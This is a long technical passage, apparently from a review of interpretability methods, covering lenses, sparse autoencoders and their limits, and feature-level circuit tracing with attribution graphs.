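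In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words from the lens were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to the next fragment of "crookedly". The changing-set picture predicts this kind of sequence, in which an intermediate result gives way to the answer. If the layers were only refining a guess about the next token, neither number would appear.

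The tuned lens tends to miss such intermediate steps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, attributes this to the lens's training. The lens learns what usually ends up in the final stream after a given earlier activation, so it can output conclusions that the model has not yet reached. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, which leaves later layers less room to compute new conclusions from it.

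The words found with the lens also affect what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer as its sport, swapping the lens directions for "soccer" and "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". A harder case is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", which the model might answer in two steps, by identifying France and then its capital. The reviewer considers whether the model instead just combines a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities. In that case, changing "France" and changing "Paris" should be about equally effective. Across prompts of this kind, changing the intermediate word worked significantly better in the middle layers, which supports the two-step account. The reviewer reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts the two changes were about equally effective.

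At most about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the stream's activations. To test how much this small part matters, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that the lens directions could rebuild, typically 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They then repeated the sport experiment with each part, scaled to equal size. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

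Some of that difference comes from the method, which selects directions by their effect on the words the model produces. What the method leaves out can still matter for other purposes, such as grammar. Sonnet 4.5 used the past tense correctly when continuing a past-tense passage, even though "past" appeared in the lens only when the question asked about the tense.

The original lens's output was also mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* shows that the method was partly responsible. The R-lens changes how derivatives pass back through the normalisation and MLP blocks, so that errors accumulate less. With this change, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14 in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated. The smallest models tested showed no improvement. In October 2026, Anthropic reported preliminary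 results for another version, the J++ lens, which fits separate Jacobians to different groups of activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens identified intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version.

For older and smaller models, the logit lens may still be the better choice. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. It also recovered the following five tokens better at the only layer where this was tested. This is weak evidence, because a self-described beginner fit the Jacobian lens on at most 150 sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Even the best lens finds only concepts that match its vocabulary, mostly single tokens, and is likely to produce false positives, according to the review. It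 also doesn't show which components computed a concept.

### Where the picture misleads

A feature's direction can change between layers, although the changing-set picture can suggest that it stays fixed. Adding to a vector never rotates what was already there, so the direction changes only if blocks write the change. Suppose that "basketball" lies along (1, 0) at one layer and along (0.8, 0.6) a few layers later. The blocks in between must have added (−0.2, 0.6), a vector of length 0.63. A description by component would include this substantial update, but a description in terms of meaning would omit it because the feature still means "basketball".

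This drift is one reason the logit lens does badly in early layers, and it could explain why elements in the multi-layer dictionary were active at so few layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the tuned lens's translations before encoding the stream, which should bring the layers closer to a common set of directions. The elements did not clearly become active at more layers, so either drift is not the main cause or the tuned lens doesn't correct it well enough.

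A feature can also fade without any block cancelling it, because the stream grows longer as it passes through the network and the model rescales it before each block reads it. If a feature has a strength of 2 when the stream has length 10, its strength after rescaling to length one is 0.2. If the stream later grows to length 40 while the feature stays at 2, this falls to 0.05. Information still stays in the stream until a block erases it, as Elhage and colleagues observed, but later blocks receive a weaker signal. If a feature keeps its share of the growing stream, later blocks must be reinforcing it, even if it seems simply to persist.

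Balagansky and colleagues found a related effect in the dictionaries for Gemma 2. Each element becomes active only above a learned threshold, and the average threshold rises with the length of the residual stream vector. Accounting for this rise improved their matches between layers. Comparing raw strengths across layers can therefore be misleading, because the same value can represent a strong feature in an early layer and a weak one in a later layer.

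A feature can also build up over several layers. Suppose that heads in layers 5 to 9 each add 0.2 along the same direction, and a dictionary registers the feature only when the total exceeds 0.5. The feature would seem to appear at layer 7, even though that layer added no more than the others. Similarly, Gao and Gao found twenty heads that together store a sentence's class along a common direction. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate results of longer sums appear in the expected order, but each occupies a band of layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order of the steps than for the idea that each layer performs one of them.

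Finally, the features researchers observe never capture the whole stream. The multi-layer dictionaries failed to reconstruct about 10 percent of the variance in Pythia models, 21 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 30 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions also made the models' predictions worse. The missing part might be noise, features too rare for the dictionary to learn, or structures that don't fit the hypothesis that only a few directions are active at once.

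There may be several reasonable ways to divide even the part that the dictionaries rebuild into features. If researchers divide adjacent layers differently, a single element in one layer will seem to influence many elements in the next. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* reports that this usually happens, and that there are too many connections to understand easily. A simple step in the model's computation could therefore look complicated just because the two dictionaries describe it in different terms.

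## How features are found, and how far the results can be trusted

Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produced many of the dictionary elements described in earlier sections. An SAE finds directions from the activations alone, on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, which researchers normally train on a single location in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run a large amount of text through the model, record the activation vector x at that location for each token, and train the SAE to output the same vector it receives. The encoder turns x into a list of strengths, one for each element of the dictionary:

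f = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each strength by the direction d of its element, a vector of length one, and adds up the results:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b_dec

The two b's are learned offsets. A dictionary with more elements than x has entries could rebuild x in endless ways, so the loss also penalises the total strength:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

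Suppose a single feature of strength s is active and the SAE has found its direction exactly. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 comes out as 1.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 comes out as zero. A higher λ therefore leaves fewer active elements to interpret on each token, but it understates strong features more and drops more of the weak ones.

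*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several newer designs meant to ease this conflict. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty and keep the k largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more elements than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each element and set its strength to zero below that threshold. In every design, someone still has to choose how sparse the result should be.

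A transcoder has the same two parts, but researchers train it to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes a vector the model has already computed. Each element of a transcoder acts like an extra neuron that reads along one direction and writes along another. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are more interpretable than SAEs. Cross-layer transcoders, which also write to later layers, are mainly useful for building circuits.

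### The results that persuaded the field

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer. They chose SAEs over more powerful methods of finding sparse directions because they worried that those might recover features the model couldn't access. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is.

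"Towards Monosemanticity" studied one dictionary of 4,096 elements in detail, setting aside 460 that were never or almost never active. One author then rated elements and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of activation levels, since looking at only the strongest can mislead, as it would have with the "prime factors" neuron. The rater scored 412 activation ranges from 162 elements and neurons. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for dictionary elements, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

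Ratings from a single member of the research team are weak evidence for a general claim, but an automated test gave a similar result. Claude received a description of each element or neuron and judged which tokens that element or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for elements and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The strongest evidence came from interventions. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how they affect the output, so interventions with sensible effects provide an independent check. Setting the element for Arabic script to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing elements at high values made it produce text that matched their descriptions. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random seed and found close counterparts in it to the elements for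 Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text). The correlation between the activations in each pair was 0.85 to 0.92.

A few weeks earlier, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had reported similar results for the residual streams of two Pythia models. They scored each element by how well a language model could predict its activations from a written description. On average, the elements scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, PCA and ICA. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. The scores were also modest in absolute terms, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.57 for the first five elements of one dictionary.

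Cunningham and colleagues then tested their dictionary elements on the task of choosing the right name. They had to patch fewer dictionary elements than PCA components to make the model answer as if the prompt contained a different name.

These were small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million elements. In each, fewer than 300 elements were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One element responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. Templeton and colleagues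 cautioned that an element for lying might show only that the model represents the concept of lying, not that it lies.

Many elements in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. Dead elements made up 2 percent of the smallest dictionary, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working elements.

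### What a dictionary leaves out

These studies established that SAEs find many directions that people can describe and that affect the model's output as expected. This does not by itself show that the dictionary lists the model's own units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that nobody could find a different set, add a missing unit or split an existing one. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

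The error term is the most direct evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on the same layer of GPT-2 small:

| Elements in the dictionary | Active per token | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 40 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes less than 60 percent of the error. The first doubling lowers the error by 0.50, but the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 elements, lowers it by only 0.07.

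The last column compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. This comparison is lenient, because a model with a zeroed residual stream predicts very badly. For example, if the intact model had a loss of 3 nats per token and the zeroed one had a loss of 11 (invented numbers), recovering 98 percent of the difference would still leave the loss 0.16 nats above the intact model's. Bricken and colleagues reported 79 percent for their main dictionary and 94.5 percent for one with 131,072 elements. They advised treating such figures with caution, since each further gain is likely to require many more rare features.

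### Elements that split, combine and absorb

A larger dictionary also describes the same activations differently. Bricken and colleagues found one element for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 elements and three in a dictionary of 4,096. They call this feature splitting. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to single digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, though the researchers couldn't make sense of it at first.

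Splitting doesn't have to be a problem. The element for digits turned out to reflect a real regularity. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit is never another digit. Bricken and colleagues suggested that there is an ideal set of very specific features and that a small dictionary summarises it. On that view, the size of the dictionary sets the level of detail, like the scale of a map.

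Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones. If so, every element in a larger dictionary should resemble one in a smaller dictionary. But 657 of the 1,536 elements in their second-smallest dictionary had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. For example, an element for "make sure" had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbour. Adding unmatched elements to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information that it lacked.

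Other elements seemed to combine several from the smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", both active at strength 1. Two separate elements have a total strength of 2. A single element for blue squares, pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. With three colours and three shapes, there are nine combined elements instead of six separate ones, which a large dictionary can fit more easily than a small one.

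Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary's 49,152 elements. The second SAE split the element for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of an element's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right element from five options 73 percent of the time. However, the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many elements may also contain something that their parts don't capture.

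Combination can also make an element fail without warning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an element that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, a separate element for "short" was active. Its direction overlapped only slightly with "starts with S", but it was active about five times as strongly as the main element normally is, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" element damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers removed the part of its direction that overlapped with "starts with S".

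This is called absorption, and the arithmetic is the same as in the blue-square example. Because "short" always starts with S, one element that points along both the "short" and "starts with S" directions can replace two. Unlike the blue-square example, absorption doesn't need extra elements. In a toy experiment with four features and a dictionary of four elements, the SAE recovered all the features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

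Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Bricken and colleagues may have seen an early case. Their main element for Arabic script was inactive on the prefix that means "the", but another element specific to Arabic was active there. Absorption is a worse problem than splitting when an element is used as a detector, such as for deception, because it is hard to predict from the element's description where it will fail to activate.

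### Different runs, different dictionaries

The random weights an SAE starts from affect which elements it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the elements of each pair to maximize total similarity, and counted an element as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 elements for an MLP block in Pythia 160M, and 30 percent of their 131,072 elements for one in Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the elements in a typical dictionary appeared in no other.

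Descriptions of the unshared elements scored lower on average, but many were still good. One of these elements, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some features that people could easily interpret.

SAEs with an L1 penalty were also more consistent than TopK SAEs, and smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones. These differences may explain why earlier work was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for instance, reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed.

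Seed dependence also weakens some of the evidence that features persist from layer to layer. Balagansky and colleagues matched elements between SAEs for different layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that all of those SAEs had started from the same seed, and think the good matches probably depend on this.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements, and measured how often each element of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, an element reappeared in about 75 percent of them, but most elements reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with the figures from Paulo and Belrose, because the model and dictionary size differed and only the decoder vectors had to match.

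Removing a set of stable elements damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable elements being active less often. Descriptions of unstable elements more often mentioned fragments of words, while descriptions of stable elements more often mentioned phrases.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable elements are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so all of them would count as unstable, but both sets span the same three dimensions. In GPT-2, the subspace that contained most of the unstable elements in one run also fit those in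 other runs well. However, some overlap is to be expected because these subspaces are large. Their effective size is around 60 percent of the stream's dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable elements.

They also built a more stable dictionary by pooling the elements from several runs, removing duplicates, keeping those most likely to reappear and training the result briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They list several other recent remedies, including ensembles of SAEs, training on text that the model itself generated, and tying elements to typical data points. These methods can make dictionaries more reproducible, but a reproducible element can still be wrong because the sparsity penalty rewards absorption in every run. An element for "starts with S", for example, could reappear every time with the same exceptions.

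### Readable features without a trained model

The case for SAEs relies heavily on people or language models being able to describe what the elements respond to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and asked a language model to describe the elements. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate as those for the trained models. Their accuracy was near chance only when the researchers also gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

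That control suggests that the readability comes from the text. Even in a random network, the same token always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find elements that respond to particular words. Descriptions of these elements are accurate, but they don't describe anything the network has learned to compute.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model, many elements responded to single tokens and others made little sense, and their scores did distinguish the trained model from the shuffled one. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were small, but it narrowed as the models grew. Even so, elements in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models stayed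 specific to a few tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the average score is not reliable evidence of learned features, but it does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, the element directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of those values. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the standard tests:

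| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few elements | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second version can still learn a lot in training, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to the starting one. But the comparison shows that a dictionary can score well on all four tests even if its directions are far from the best ones.

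### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance.

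In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. One of those three was the Matryoshka SAE, a recent design whose smaller dictionaries, nested inside the full one, must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This is meant to keep general features from being split into specific ones. In this test, it recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

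The artificial data may be harder for an SAE than real activations, because its directions were random and 32 times as numerous as the dimensions. The result still shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features, even when every assumption behind the SAE holds.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a real model, GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. The main variables were already known: the name that occurs once, the repeated name and the order in which they first appear. For each relevant part of the circuit, they built a dictionary directly from these three variables:

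x ≈ average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Each u is the average activation over prompts where a variable has a particular value, minus the average over all prompts. Swapping one u for another should change that variable and leave the others alone. An edit counted as successful if the model then predicted the same next token as when the researchers patched in the activation from a prompt that had the new value.

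Makelov and colleagues tested whether they could make the same edits by removing one SAE element and adding another. An SAE with a separate element for every combination of names and order could pass this test by overwriting the entire activation, so they also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. SAEs with the original L1 design did markedly worse than the dictionary built from known variables. TopK SAEs were competitive with that dictionary, as were gated SAEs, which compute whether an element is active separately from how strong it is.

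However, the successful SAEs were trained on prompts from this task, and the TopK ones used three active elements to match the three variables. SAEs of the original design did even worse at editing when they were trained on ordinary web text, and their reconstructions preserved less of the model's ability to do the task. SAEs can therefore isolate a model's variables under favourable conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose dictionary would contain them.

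As a control, Makelov and colleagues fixed the element directions at their random starting values, and the edits became much less accurate. The learned directions clearly mattered on this task, unlike on the standard tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. A test with known variables can evidently detect differences that the standard tests miss, but researchers have to work out the variables first, which so far has mostly been possible for simple, repetitive prompts.

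### Dictionaries as working tools

Many researchers who accept these criticisms still use SAEs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, seed dependence and splitting are reasons to check a finding in more than one dictionary. Absorption is a harder problem because changing a dictionary's size or sparsity doesn't remove it.

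In June 2026, Anthropic described SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Its researchers start from a conversation in which a model behaved in a worrying way, look for important active elements, and use them to monitor other conversations or trace the cause of the behaviour. Their main complaints were practical, since even a short conversation can produce thousands of active elements, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

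One attempted fix is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In a test on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, the assistant answered a number puzzle incorrectly. The most active elements of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active element of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged elements as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. They were less useful for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent for the ordinary elements, which often identify specific words. Averaging gives researchers far fewer elements to read, but it discards the position of each token, which they would need to trace how the model computed its answer.

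## Circuits whose nodes are features

A dictionary describes what a model represents at one place in the network. To explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers also need to know which features affect the answer and how earlier features produce later ones. They can study this with the circuit methods developed for heads and blocks, using dictionary features as the nodes.

### Sparse feature circuits

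Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M, a model small enough for them to train SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Since an SAE never rebuilds its vector exactly, they write each activation as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b + ε

where ε is the error term. Every strength f is a node, and so is every ε. Including the errors means that the nodes together still add up to the original model. It also reveals how far a behaviour depends on whatever the dictionaries missed, which was 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

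A node's score estimates how much patching it would change the output. Attribution with a single gradient underestimated the effects of some nodes in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the original activation and its replacement. In the earlier invented example, a gradient of 0.4 and a change of 1.5 gave an estimate of 0.6 for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient falls steadily to 0.27 over that change, its average is about 0.33, and the estimate becomes 0.5. The circuit consists of all nodes whose score exceeds a threshold, and a similar calculation selects the edges.

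In tests on subject-verb agreement, the inputs ranged from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's ability to do the task, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

The comparison is less decisive than it appears from these numbers. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including those in the residual stream, where the argument from rotation implies there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues reopened the question in 2026 using neurons in the narrower sense. The feature circuits also benefited from error nodes, each of which counts as one node but is an entire vector, so it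 can carry far more information than one coordinate. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the comparison unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing only those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

A circuit small enough to read explains less of the model's behavior. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", a stricter threshold left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21. These nodes form two pathways: in one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs; in the other, features that detect the start of the relative clause help move this information to the clause's end, just before the verb.

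### Removing a cue from a classifier

If people can understand the nodes, they should be able to remove the ones a model shouldn't use. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations for biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession.

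The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. After inspecting examples of each, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to the task, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
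| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50 percent on gender means that the output carries no information about gender. Removing the features brought accuracy close to that level, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers couldn't repeat the procedure with neurons because almost none were interpretable, so they used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those neurons worked much less well.

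Removing equal numbers of features and coordinates probably favours features, since the agreement task had already shown that each coordinate has less effect than a feature. Gender is also an easy cue for a person to recognise. The experiment is still unusually strong evidence that features are useful in practice, because plausible but wrong descriptions would have led the researchers to remove the wrong nodes.

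### A replacement for the MLP blocks

In these circuits, the influence of one feature on another often passes through MLP neurons. Its strength is then a gradient, which may change as soon as the input does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this by replacing the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

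f(i) = JumpReLU(W_enc(i) × x(i))

m̂(i) = W_dec(1→i) × f(1) + W_dec(2→i) × f(2) + … + W_dec(i→i) × f(i)

Here x(i) is the stream at layer i, f(i) lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and m̂(i) is the approximation to the MLP output m(i). Training minimises the total error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7 percent. A version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active and an error of 11.5 percent.

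Writing to several layers shortens the explanation, because models often repeat a feature in layer after layer to keep it strong as the residual stream grows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1. On another analogy prompt, paths from the input to the answer averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. However, the replacement no longer has the same causal structure as the model. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. If the model really does this, the shorter explanation omits this interaction.

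The most demanding test is to run the model with all its MLP blocks replaced. Ameisen and colleagues did this on text that the 18-layer model continued correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. The replacement model's top token matched the original's in about half of cases. The interpretability company Goodfire got a similar figure, 59 percent, for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Approximating each MLP's output well doesn't guarantee a good replacement model, because errors in early layers change the inputs to later features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats reconstruction and replacement as separate goals.

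### From a prompt to a graph

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the error at each layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the errors supply whatever the features lack, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

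Freezing makes the remaining connections linear. An attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t)

where f_s is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is how much t's input increases for each unit of that strength. To compute w, one follows what s writes along every route through attention heads and residual connections, and takes the dot product of what arrives with the direction t reads. Routes through other MLP features don't count, because those features have edges of their own.

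Suppose s has strength 4 and two heads carry its output to the token where t is active. The first head attends to s's token with weight 0.5, and its value and output matrices turn s's direction into a vector whose dot product with t's reading direction is 0.3. For the second head, the attention weight is 0.2 and the dot product is 0.5. The weight of the edge from s to t is 4 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.0. The weights of all edges into t, including those from error nodes, add up to t's input before the threshold.

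Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges, for a loss of about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the choice of threshold has the following effect:

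| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score is the share of the input to nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, that comes from retained features and tokens rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Higher is better, and the score is different from the circuit completeness defined earlier. The stricter replacement score counts only paths that avoid errors all the way from the input to the output. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The advantage may depend on the design. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a newer cross-layer transcoder scored only 0.008 higher on completeness and 0.04 higher on replacement than separate TopK transcoders with the same number of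 active features.

All these scores describe influence within the graph. Unlike faithfulness for an ordinary circuit, they don't measure what the original model would do if a researcher ablated everything outside the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, by identifying Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

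They first sorted the important features by hand into groups that seemed to play the same role on this prompt, which they call supernodes. The Texas group, for example, includes a feature for law and government in Texas, although the legal part of its meaning is irrelevant here. The simplified graph contains these routes:

- Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
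- The Texas and capital features both activate features that promote "Austin", and also raise its logit directly.
- Some Dallas features raise the logit of "Austin" without going through Texas.

The graph therefore contains both the two-step route and a shortcut. But the graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for capitals in general largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed those for Texas. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

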